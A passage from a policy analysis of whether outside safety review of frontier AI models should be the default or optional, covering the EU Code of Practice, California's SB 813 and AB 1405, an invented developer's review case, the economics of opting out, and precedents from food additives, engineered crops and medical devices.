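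Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model's systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what adequate access can include, such as the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify how much access is enough in practice.

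The duty does not apply in two cases. In the first, the company has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the missing evaluation in its model report.

Because so few qualified evaluators exist, this exception could apply often. A developer could also trigger it by offering evaluators poor pay, little time or weak access. If the AI Office learns of a failed search only from the model report, it may not find out until the day of release. Requiring developers to tell the office as soon as the search fails would give officials time to suggest an evaluator or question the terms offered.

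### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

In the other case, which is the nearest thing in the Code to a lighter route, a company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a reference model that has already been through the full process. Models on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as references. The company must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it.

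Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the new model must not introduce materially different ways of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions still assesses the model and sends the AI Office a report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish a summary of that report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise calls for on its most capable models.

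This route saves scarce evaluators from examining a cheaper, weaker version of a model they have already tested. But the company itself compares the two models, and it may not report its reasons until release. It also has an incentive to choose benchmarks on which the new model looks ordinary. A regulator could limit this by naming the benchmarks in advance and having someone else run them.

If the reference model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the company has six months to find another reference or apply the full set of duties to the newer model. That is a long time if the newly discovered danger is, for example, an ability to break into hospital networks.

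The Code allows small and medium-sized companies simpler procedures because they have less capacity, and it may exempt them from some reporting. A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, so it is a better reason to reduce paperwork than to drop testing.

### California: verification for those who want it

On 9 September 2026, the governor of California signed two laws on private AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates the official status of independent verification organization. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can apply for this status, what qualifies them for it and what would make them lose it. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

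AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. Under that definition, a firm that only tests whether a model can write malicious software would probably not have to register.

Developers may decline all of this without explaining why. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the new chapter does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit in order to develop or deploy AI in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

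Verification brings very little benefit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, and a judge might well have admitted such evidence anyway. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The public may not learn much either. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in access, which would help outsiders decide how far to trust the result. But AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. Verifiers designated under SB 813 must report each year to the agency and the legislature, mainly on their methods, funding and governance.

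### Safe harbours

SB 813 originally offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes through successive drafts. In 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Under one draft, if a certified product hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury described an early version as a "certification shield" that gave developers an affirmative defence.

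An affirmative defence lets a developer defeat a claim by proving that it met certain conditions, which here would have been mainly about certification. A rebuttable presumption lets the claim proceed but gives the certificate extra weight. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have made a hard task harder, perhaps without changing the result in a strong case. The enacted text contains neither protection.

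A generous safe harbour gives a developer a reason to enter a review that it could otherwise avoid. It can also reduce a cautious company's fear that looking for problems will create evidence against it. An audit report listing unrepaired faults could be very useful to the other side in a lawsuit, so a company without protection may prefer not to have one written.

The protection disadvantages people hurt by a model that should not have been certified. It also puts pressure on the verifier. If a certificate can save a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, the developer will pay well for one and be very unhappy with a verifier that refuses. California avoided this problem by offering almost nothing, so it relies on customers, insurers or other laws to create demand for certificates.

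The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues want would protect a different group, people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith, provided auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Such a safe harbour would stop a company from threatening an honest tester with legal action, but it would not excuse the company for a careless release.

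A narrower safe harbour for developers might also work. It could cover only the risks the verifier examined and the version it tested, and not apply if the developer withheld information. Calder would have some protection if Heron caused a harm that a competent cyber test had missed, but none if Calder had given Heron a tool for controlling other computers the week after the test.

### Competing private verifiers

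Sexton sets out the main argument for using private firms. Because they work for the laboratories, they would balance oversight with commercial pressures, and so improve safety without American companies losing their lead. Private firms can also add capacity. In the earlier queue example, a government office that could review four models a month received seven. A few private firms could review the other three, and competing for the work would give them a reason to develop quicker and better tests.

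Different verifiers also use different methods, so one firm may notice what another overlooks. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits outside assessors with independent methods and specialist expertise but insists that they complement a company's internal processes rather than replace them.

This depends on what the customer wants. A bank deciding whether to use Heron might pay for the strictest verifier, because a bad result would hurt the bank. Calder might only want permission to release. If Calder chooses and pays the verifier, firms can compete for its business by being easy to satisfy.

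Letting Calder choose its verifiers can do harm even when every verifier is honest. Suppose that Heron is unsafe and that each verifier has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If Calder hires one, Heron has a 20% chance of passing. If Calder can quietly hire three and show the regulator only the best report, the chance rises to 49%, and with five it rises to 67%. This assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If they all used the same weak test, they would tend to make the same mistake, so hiring more of them would help Calder less, but the first one would also be less reliable.

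The obvious remedy is to require Calder to register each verifier with the regulator before work starts, and to require the verifier to file its result with the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A regulator could go further and assign verifiers itself. That would remove most of the verifiers' incentive to be lenient, but also some of the competition on price and speed.

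SB 813 takes a more modest approach. It lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but bars payment that depends on the result. A verifier could not accept a bonus for passing Heron, but it could still hope that satisfying Calder would get it hired again next year.

Staff can have the same hope about their careers. An auditor registered under AB 1405 cannot assign staff to audit a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months, and people working on an audit cannot negotiate for a job with the company during it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law omits that ban. An employee could therefore audit Calder leniently and apply for a job there days later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

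They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This non-profit body could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. To be effective, it would probably need to repeat a sample of audits on the models themselves, because a lenient audit can still have good paperwork.

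Shared standards would make leniency easier to detect, but few exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them. According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds, warning that a registry without clear standards would create distrust. The software industry group BSA objected instead that SB 813 might cause California to drift away from international standards. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, but this helps only where good standards exist.

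A regulator might publish what a verifier must find out but keep some of the test questions secret, for the same reason the American cyber benchmark is classified.

### The terms to settle

The rules for any lighter route must specify who grants it, what evidence the developer must supply, how long it lasts, whether the public sees the reasons for granting it, and what sends a model back to full review. The European and Californian arrangements differ greatly on these points.

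| | "Similarly safe" models under the EU Code | Verification under SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The provider decides, and the AI Office can challenge the decision | Nobody, since the developer needs no permission |
| Evidence | Benchmark scores and a comparison with a reference model | An audit, usually of the developer's controls |
| How long it lasts | While the conditions still hold | No fixed period |
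| Published reasons | None required | None required |
| Return to full review | Up to six months after the reference model loses its status | No full review to return to |

Whoever grants the lighter route should not profit from granting it. A verifier can collect the evidence, but a public body should make any decision that would reduce testing of a dangerous model. A fixed expiry date is simple, but AI systems change too often for it to be enough. Brundage and colleagues would attach explicit assumptions to every audit finding and have the finding lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds.

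Publishing the reasons for each approval, like the summaries suggested earlier for EU rebuttals, would help outsiders check for favouritism and show other developers what they have to prove. Publishing only the names of successful applicants would prompt complaints from rivals without showing them how to qualify. The notice can leave out anything that would help an attacker.

### Calder applies

Suppose that full review is the default and takes 30 days, and that Calder's model Heron went through it before its release on 1 June. Calder now wants to release a smaller model, Heron Compact, to the public on 1 October. On 1 August it applies for a lighter route, arguing that Compact is no more dangerous than Heron. Calder will run Compact only on its own servers.

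The reviewer picks a verifier from its list. The verifier tests the version that Calder plans to release, with its safeguards off, on 100 tasks in each of three areas.

| Tasks completed out of 100 | Heron | Heron Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | 61 | 44 |
| Planning dangerous biological work | 38 | 21 |
| Working unsupervised for long periods | 20 | 27 |

The cyber result is less reassuring than it looks because Compact costs a tenth as much to run as Heron, so an attacker could make ten attempts for the price of one. The reviewer therefore asks for a second test in which both models have the same budget. Compact's score rises to 47, still well below Heron's, and the reviewer accepts the claim for cyber and biological risks.

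Calder argues that the higher score for unsupervised work is a fluke. It may be right, since a gap of seven tasks in 100 could easily arise by chance. But full review is the default, so the doubt counts against Calder, and the reviewer sends Compact for full testing in that area only. Those tests find no serious problem. Compact goes on sale on 1 October as planned, and the reviewer has saved its cyber and biology specialists a month of work.

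The decision lasts six months. The reviewer publishes a one-page notice that names the verifier, gives the grounds for each risk and lists the assumptions. Compact must return to full review if Calder weakens its safeguards, gives it new tools, trains it further in a way that raises any of the scores, or learns of a serious incident. It must also return if the reviewer withdraws its approval of Heron.

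In December, researchers discover that Heron can break into a common type of industrial control system. The original review had not tested for this, so the reviewer reopens Heron's case, and Calder can no longer use Compact's comparison with Heron as evidence about cyber risk. Calder has 14 days to submit Compact for full cyber testing. Until the tests are finished, it may offer Compact's hacking-related functions only to customers the reviewer has approved.

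That remedy works because Calder controls the servers. If it had asked to publish Compact's weights, the reviewer would have had to finish the cyber tests before 1 October, however good the comparison with Heron looked.

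## Why a developer would stay in full review or leave it

A developer that can choose its route has to compare what full review gives it with what full review costs. The lighter route has costs and benefits too, so only the differences count. Let B be the extra benefit of full review, P the extra cost of preparing for it, R the extra risk that comes from disclosing more, D the number of days it adds before release, and V the value of a day. The developer does better to stay when

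B > P + R + D × V

Preparation includes staff time, computing and special versions of the model for testers. The disclosure risk is the expected loss from a leak of trade secrets, a lawsuit that uses the reviewer's findings, or restrictions that officials place on the model because of the results. D is the number of days that review adds before release, so it is zero if the review ends before the developer's own tests do. V is the profit that the developer permanently loses for each day of delay. The developer loses little if a customer buys a day later, but much more if the customer signs a year's contract with a rival.

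### What full review can be worth

The value of legal protection to a developer is the amount by which it reduces the damages the developer can expect to pay. If full review cut the chance of a $500 million judgment from 4% to 2%, the protection would be worth $10 million. This protection would add nothing to B if the lighter route also provided it.

A developer that takes the lighter route loses the profit it would have made on federal sales. The incentive to stay in full review for the sake of government contracts is therefore as large as that profit, and is zero for a company that sells only to consumers.

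Customers' trust brings a developer extra sales from buyers who want an outsider to have checked the model. These buyers cannot easily judge the model themselves, which makes it what economists call a credence good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates how developers, evaluators and buyers interact, treats benchmark scores as buyers' substitute for judging a model directly. But buyers who cannot judge a model may also be unable to tell a demanding review from an easy one, in which case a certificate from the lighter route helps sell the model just as well.

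When review warns a developer of faults before release, it saves the developer the cost of discovering them afterwards. B includes this saving only for faults that both the developer's own testers and the lighter route would have missed. Government testers with classified knowledge are the most likely to find such faults.

Finally, full review may lower the chance of later intervention, such as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The benefit is the reduction in the probability of a suspension multiplied by the cost of that suspension.

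A developer choosing between full review and the lighter route mostly leaves out harm to outsiders. If someone used a model to attack a hospital, the patients would bear most of the loss, and the developer would bear only what reached it through courts, regulators or damage to its reputation. A developer can therefore be better off taking the lighter route even when that leaves everyone else worse off.

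### A large developer and a small one

Suppose that full review costs $5 million and adds ten days, while the lighter route costs $1 million and adds none. Each day of delay costs a large developer $20 million and a small one $0.2 million. Suppose also, for simplicity, that both routes carry the same disclosure risk.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preparation | $4 million | $4 million |
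| Ten days' delay | $200 million | $2 million |
| Extra benefit needed to stay | $204 million | $6 million |
| The same, if review adds no delay | $4 million | $4 million |

Delay accounts for nearly all of the large developer's cost of full review. If the reviewer works alongside the company's own testers and finishes when they do, the developer's cost falls by 98%, and even a modest benefit would justify staying in full review. The same arrangement cuts the small developer's cost by only a third.

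The cost of a day's delay is hard to estimate, and $20 million may be too high. Calder, the invented developer, has annual revenue of $8 billion, or about $22 million a day, but most of its customers would keep paying for its previous model during a delay. If each day of delay cost Calder $5 million, the benefit it would need to justify staying in full review would fall from $204 million to $54 million.

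Full review costs the small developer less but may be harder for it to justify, because many of the benefits also grow with the size of the business. If a day lost after release costs as much as a day lost before it, a 30-day suspension would cost the large developer $600 million and the small one $6 million. If full review delayed release by ten days, it would have to cut the chance of suspension by 34 percentage points for that benefit alone to justify the large developer staying. The small developer would need a cut of 100 points. Without the delay, the large developer would need a cut of less than one point, and the small one 67 points.

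### Defaults work on people

This comparison is the same whichever route is the default, so a developer that calculated perfectly and could switch routes without effort or expense would end up in the same one either way. Defaults strongly affect people because people calculate imperfectly and switching usually takes some effort or money.

Some American employers enrol new staff in a retirement savings plan unless they object. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a study in which over 85% of new hires took part, nearly double the earlier rate. Leaving a default takes effort, and people put it off. They also fear losses more than they value equal gains, and may take the default as advice. These influences are strongest when the choice is confusing and the person has no firm preference.

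In 2010 a Federal Reserve rule applied the same idea to bank overdrafts. Banks could no longer charge for overdrafts on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service. Regulators hoped inertia would protect people who overdrew often.

The banks wanted to keep the fees, so they pressed customers to consent. They sent pre-addressed cards, added a button to the cash machine, stationed employees beside it and telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. New customers had to tick a box whichever way they decided, so they could no longer keep the default by doing nothing. In one survey, nearly half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

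Acceptance rates varied widely. At one large bank, 53% of existing customers who had overdrawn at least ten times a year had accepted the service by November 2010, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. A federal study of several large banks found that 45% of heavy users and 15% of all account holders had accepted it by the end of that year. Community banks that offered the service reported an acceptance rate of 60% across all accounts.

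Most customers of the large banks kept the default, but the people regulators most wanted to protect were the least likely to keep it. Some of them may have valued the overdraft service, but over 75% of recent overdrafters in a 2012 survey said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a motivated firm opposes it and can reach the people choosing, and those people find the choice confusing and have uncertain preferences.

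### Why firms are different

A developer that dislikes full review can leave without anyone else's agreement. It is also unlikely to stay because it misunderstands its options. Defaults have little effect on people who understand their alternatives, and a frontier developer employs lawyers who can explain them.

In company law, almost every American state lets shareholders collect damages from directors who fail to take proper care, unless the company's articles say otherwise. According to Willis, directors had got a waiver into the articles of 99 of the 100 largest companies on the Fortune list. This shows that a default alone won't stop well-advised firms from leaving if they want to. It doesn't prove that developers would leave a review whose certificate was worth having, because a company loses very little by adopting a waiver.

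Experience with credit cards suggests that a better way to keep developers in full review is to reduce what they gain by leaving. Another American rule required card issuers to get a customer's consent before charging for spending over the limit. Issuers made little effort to get it, because other rules had capped the fees and made them not worth pursuing. In the example, removing the ten-day delay reduces the gain from leaving far more effectively than a longer opt-out form.

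The default can still affect a company in smaller ways. Someone has to sign the notice of withdrawal, and may have to explain it after an accident. Employees who favour review can also argue for it more easily when it is the normal procedure than when it is an extra step.

The default also affects how much a developer learns about its options. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) point out in *Rethinking Nudge* that when learning about the options is difficult or expensive, people may stay in a default, but they may also leave it without knowing what they are giving up. A small developer that would have to pay lawyers $300,000 to learn what full review involves might reject it without finding out. A short public guide and a free preliminary meeting would help such a company more than they would help Calder.

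### Setting a price on the exit

Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls the conditions for replacing a default "altering rules". A law can make these conditions easy to meet or difficult enough to deter some parties but not others. He calls a default that is difficult to replace "sticky" and places it between an ordinary default and a mandatory rule.

He illustrates the idea with 100 pairs of people making contracts. Changing a standard term would gain 20 pairs $100 each and the other 80 only $5 each, and each change would cost outsiders $20. If changing the term is free, every pair does it, and the overall gain is $400. If it costs $100.01, nobody does. If it costs $5.01, only the 20 pairs with the most to gain do, and the overall gain is about $1,500. If each change instead costs outsiders $25, free changes produce an overall loss of $100, while changes that cost $5.01 still produce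 an overall gain of about $1,400.

A flat cost for leaving review works when each exit does the same harm, because a high private gain is then a good reason to allow the exit. In AI review, however, the developers that gain most by leaving may also have the most dangerous models. Suppose leaving costs $10 million and, for simplicity, full review has no extra benefits. A large developer that would save $204 million by leaving pays the $10 million and leaves, while a small developer that would save only $6 million stays. The reviewer then spends its time on the small developer's model, and the large developer's model goes through the lighter route.

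A price that rises with the size of the business reverses the result. If leaving cost each developer the value of 15 days, the large one would face a charge of $300 million and stay, while the small one would face $3 million and leave. A regulator cannot observe the value of a day but could charge a share of revenue instead. However, a company like Tarn, the invented open-weight developer, earns little and so would be charged little, even though its model has dangerous cyber skills. Linking the price to measured capability would fix this, provided someone had tested Tarn's model.

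The law could discourage opt-outs without charging a fee, by requiring the board to approve each one or the developer to publish its reasons. It could also make an opt-out expire after one model, so that the developer has to decide again for the next. Willis discusses a similar rule for overdrafts, under which customers would have to consent before each transaction. Extra paperwork would do little to deter a large developer, but having to explain its decision publicly might deter it.

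### Using the default to bring out information

A default can also push the better-informed party to reveal what it knows. In *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, Boardman (2013) describes a penalty default as a rule that fills a gap in a contract with a term at least one party dislikes, so that the parties reveal information by agreeing on a different one. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the concept, and scholars have argued ever since about which real rules fit it.

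A developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. If full review is the default, the developer would have to share some of that knowledge to avoid a ten-day delay, so the default could help the regulator learn about the model.

An opt-out that requires developers to disclose information can fail if the information is embarrassing. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can try to avoid heavier duties by showing that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones. A start-up that has just raised $1 billion by telling investors its model is among the most advanced may prefer to accept those duties. Keeping the evidence confidential would encourage such companies to apply, but would limit what the regulator could publish about its reasons.

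### When silence counts as bad news

Some economic theory implies that developers would submit to review even if it were entirely optional. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers may disclose the quality of their goods without being legally required to, because buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding poor quality.

Suppose that five models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for safety in a full review, and that customers know these scores but not which model would get which. If every developer stays silent, customers assume that each model would score 50, the average. The developers of the two best models can do better by publishing their scores. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer of the model that scores 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, and the developer of the model that scores 30 follows. Only the worst model is left,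 and customers can conclude that its score is 10.

AI review often fails to meet the conditions this argument depends on. If it met them, the default would hardly matter, because every developer except the one with the worst model would want a full review.

Developers will disclose their scores only if doing so is not too burdensome. Suppose a developer must give up the equivalent of 25 points to get its score. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, but the one with 50 does not, because it would gain only 20 points over the silent average. Three of the five then stay silent, and customers can no longer tell a middling model from a bad one. A large developer that skips review can also plausibly say that the delay would have done it too much harm.

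Customers must also know which developers stayed silent, and the American arrangements do not ensure this. A lighter route adds to the confusion because a developer that takes it can advertise a certificate instead of staying silent. A public list of reviewed models would therefore need to show which route each one took.

Customers can infer that a developer is hiding a result only if the developer knows its own score and customers know that it does. Before an outside test, a company may not know whether its model could help someone build a weapon, in which case declining the test is different from hiding a result.

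Finally, disclosure puts pressure on a developer only if customers care about what the review measures. A bank will want to know whether a model leaks account details. It may care less whether the model would help a stranger attack a power grid, and a security company might even see a high hacking score as a reason to buy. Disclosure pressure will therefore probably work better for faults that hurt the customer than for catastrophic risks to everyone else. Investors, insurers and governments may care about those risks, but only if they can see the results.

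### The case that rich developers stay

The cash cost of review is trivial for the largest companies. At $5 million, it is about 0.04% of the $12 billion Calder spends on AI each year. Calder also has more to lose from a suspension or a scandal than a company with few customers. A developer that asks the public to accept very powerful systems gains legitimacy by letting outsiders examine them, especially if many people already distrust the developer.

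Demanding review could also protect large developers from competition. Even without a delay, the extra $4 million equals 20 days' value for the small developer in the example and less than five hours' for the large one. Established companies may also help write the tests, and they have staff who deal with officials every day.

Unequal access to the rules can add to this advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in a letter to publish its framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, though the letter is not evidence that any small developer has lost business.

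The argument about rivals explains support for a mandate better than it explains voluntary participation. If Calder undergoes full review and its small rival skips it, Calder has raised only its own costs. Review becomes a barrier to the rival only if the rival must also undergo it, either by law or to satisfy an important customer such as the federal government. Exemptions for small companies weaken the barrier, though a start-up that outgrows its exemption would still face it at an awkward time.

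### The case that they leave

Delay costs the richest developers most, and the cost depends on what their rivals do. Suppose Calder has one serious rival, and full review is worth $100 million more to Calder than the lighter route. If the rival releases without full review, each day Calder waits costs it $20 million. If the rival also waits, Calder loses only the customers it could have won by releasing first, worth perhaps $8 million a day.

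| | Calder's extra cost of full review | Calder's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays in full review | $84 million | Stay |
| Rival takes the lighter route | $204 million | Leave |

If the rival faces the same figures, both companies may stay in full review or both may leave, and neither would gain by changing course alone. Here the default could matter even to companies with no inertia, because each can expect the other to follow it unless it hears otherwise. Joint participation is fragile, though, because if one company announces its exit, the other could follow within days.

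The default would not help if Calder gained as much from going first as it lost from going last. Full review would then cost it $204 million whatever the rival did, and both companies would leave, even if each would have preferred both to stay. Only a rule that bound them both, or a review that added no delay, would change the outcome.

A rich developer also needs a reviewer's reputation less because customers already know its name, and its own testers may find most of the faults. An unknown company might value an official certificate more, if it could afford one.

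### Observations that would favour each case

The best evidence that rich developers stay in full review would be a large company putting its most capable model through it and accepting a later launch, even after a rival had released a model without full review. If the company did this again when no law requiring review was expected, fear of regulation would be a less likely explanation. Joining a review that doesn't delay the launch is much weaker evidence, because in the example it costs a developer only $4 million.

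The opposite view would be supported if large developers left full review when it got longer or soon after a rival left, or if they sent minor models to full review and their best models through the lighter route. If small companies stayed while large ones left, that would suggest that delay in particular was the reason, since the extra preparation is a bigger burden for small companies.

Developers' lobbying would help to test the argument that they support review because it creates barriers for rivals. A company that wanted protection from competitors should favour low thresholds and oppose exemptions for small firms. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt most small companies, which is evidence against the simplest version of that argument for Anthropic.

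To find out whether the default itself matters, a regulator would have to change it while keeping the cost, delay and benefits of each route the same. There are only about five frontier developers, so one company's decision would move the participation rate by about 20 percentage points. The regulator would therefore learn more from the reasons each company gave than from the rate.

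## What firms in other industries do when they can choose their review

Frontier developers began deciding whether to submit models for outside testing in about 2023, so their record is short. American firms in other industries have faced similar choices for decades. Almost all firms in one industry use a voluntary review, but companies in another seem to skip it for more than half of their products.

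### Food ingredients

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before putting a new additive in food. When Congress created this requirement in 1958, it exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. People originally took the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026).

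Full FDA review is formally the default for a new food additive, but a company can skip it by deciding for itself that the ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The company does not have to tell the FDA.

Companies can also choose to send the FDA a notice explaining why they consider an ingredient GRAS. The agency may reply that it has no questions or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the conclusion. It can stop evaluating the notice if the company asks. A "no questions" letter is not an approval, but the company can show it to customers.

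FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis published in August 2026, counts 1,309 notices from 673 notifiers between February 1998 and March 2025. Of the 1,215 notices the FDA had finished with, it had no questions about 961 (79%), stopped evaluating 231 (19%) at the notifier's request, and found 23 (2%) insufficient. The low failure rate is hard to interpret because a company that expects a bad answer can withdraw its notice first. Holland & Knight report that some products stayed on the market after companies withdrew their notices.

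Nobody knows how many ingredients companies sell without notice. A 2011 study, based partly on industry interviews, put the number in human food at about 1,000. The FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000, including animal food. At the midpoint of that range, companies have notified the agency of about 40% of all ingredients, notified and unnotified. The share is 57% at the low end of the range and 30% at the high end.

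These figures leave out 1,740 flavourings that rely on the judgement of an expert panel. If they count as substances sold without notice, the midpoint falls to 26%. The panel is a working example of private review, although the flavour industry's trade association chooses its members.

The analysis can't show whether large firms notify more often than small ones, because it assumes that firms that skip the notice resemble those that file it. It estimates that compulsory notices would cost each affected small firm between $7,800 and $53,100, which would exceed 3% of small firms' annual revenue.

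Makers of food packaging and other materials that touch food rarely use GRAS notices, because a separate notification programme gives them market exclusivity. A notification under that programme takes effect after 120 days unless the FDA objects. The GRAS route would spare these companies the wait, but only those that file a notification get the exclusivity.

#### The 2026 proposal

The FDA objects to voluntary notices mainly because it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after a public health problem emerges. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the agency to stop companies from selling "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) substances without notifying it, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The FDA proposed a rule requiring such notice on 10 August 2026 and took comments until 9 December. Officials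 stressed at an October webinar that GRAS substances would remain exempt from approval, Sherman reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

Under the FDA's proposed GRAS rule, companies could keep selling an ingredient while the agency reviewed their notice. A company that failed to notify the FDA could also keep selling, but the agency would consider that failure when deciding which products to investigate, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). The FDA would have up to 360 days to review a notice, up from 180.

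For one year, companies could report ingredients already on sale through a shorter procedure, without submitting the safety data upfront. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, criticise this on behalf of Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, and doubt the FDA has the staff for the extra work. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) notes that the agency itself had long considered compulsory notices too demanding to administer.

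The rule may also fail in court. An article in Food Safety Magazine argues that Congress required notices for food-contact materials and new dietary ingredients but never for GRAS substances.

The FDA's experience is a warning for anyone who plans to make AI review voluntary at first and compulsory later. After almost 30 years, the agency has no list of the products it wants to bring into the system, and it has to offer easier terms to the companies that stayed out.

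### Genetically engineered crops

The same agency runs a voluntary review with much higher participation. Under a 1992 policy, the developer of a genetically engineered crop can consult the FDA before selling it as food. The developer submits a summary of its evidence on safety and nutrition, and the agency writes back when it has no further questions. No consultation takes place unless the developer starts one, though the FDA can act against unsafe food once it is on sale.

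The FDA has completed consultations on more than 150 plant varieties. Its officials have long said that, to the best of their knowledge, every genetically engineered crop on the American food market has gone through the process. This is the agency's own account, and it could have missed crops it was never told about. But a major crop would be hard to hide, because the Agriculture Department regulates field trials and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register plants engineered to make their own pesticide. Participation is probably close to complete for commodity crops such as maize and soybeans. It is less certain for gene-edited plants, some of which have needed no permit from the Agriculture Department.

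Firms take part partly because consultation adds little delay. A new engineered crop usually takes more than ten years to develop, and its developer can consult the FDA while waiting for other approvals at home and abroad. Foreign regulators often want similar evidence, so consultation also adds little paperwork.

Buyers also give crop developers a reason to seek review. Grain from many farms ends up in the same silos and ships, so a trader who accepts one doubtful variety puts the whole cargo at risk. In 2000, a maize called StarLink, which the EPA had allowed only in animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and exports suffered. StarLink's developer had not skipped an FDA consultation, but the episode showed companies throughout the supply chain how expensive a crop without full clearance could be.

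In January 2001 the FDA proposed making consultation compulsory, but it never completed the rule. High participation probably made the rule seem less urgent. Under guidance the agency issued in 2024, the developer of a gene-edited plant that raises few safety questions can hold a voluntary meeting with officials instead of a full consultation.

A few large seed companies develop most genetically engineered crops and bring one product after another to the same FDA officials, so they have reason to protect the relationship. There are no good figures on whether universities and small firms consult the FDA as often. The 2026 GRAS proposal would give all of them another reason to do so because, according to Mondaq, it exempts substances that the FDA has reviewed in a biotechnology consultation.

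### Medical devices

Medical devices normally take a lighter route to market. The most demanding route, premarket approval, requires a company to show that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most moderate-risk devices can instead take the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Most low-risk devices need neither.

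The FDA limits companies' choice between the two routes by assigning each type of device to a risk class, and a high-risk device normally needs full approval. A company can still influence which route applies by designing its product to resemble an existing one and by choosing the predicate, the existing device it is compared with.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Medical Devices* (2009) that the FDA reviewed 13,541 submissions under 510(k) and 217 original applications for premarket approval in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. So 98% took the lighter 510(k) route. The FDA cleared about 90% of the 510(k) submissions and approved 78% of the original applications. The 510(k) total included 342 submissions for high-risk devices. Congress had meant such devices to move to premarket approval after 1976, but the FDA had not finished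 the necessary rules three decades later.

The count does not separate companies by size. The standard fee for full approval is about 22 times the 510(k) fee, and small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee on either route. Clinical trials are often the larger burden, and the fee discount does not reduce it.

#### What recalls can show

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the lighter 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had full approval, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review.

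The higher number of recalls does not show that 510(k) devices are more likely to fail, because far more of them reach the market. The 80 recalls of 510(k) devices equal about 0.7% of the devices cleared in the five years the GAO studied, while the 21 recalls of fully approved devices equal about 12% of those given full approval. These are not true recall rates, because the recall and approval figures cover different periods and many of the recalled devices were older. But they show that a route can account for most recalls and still have the lower recall rate.

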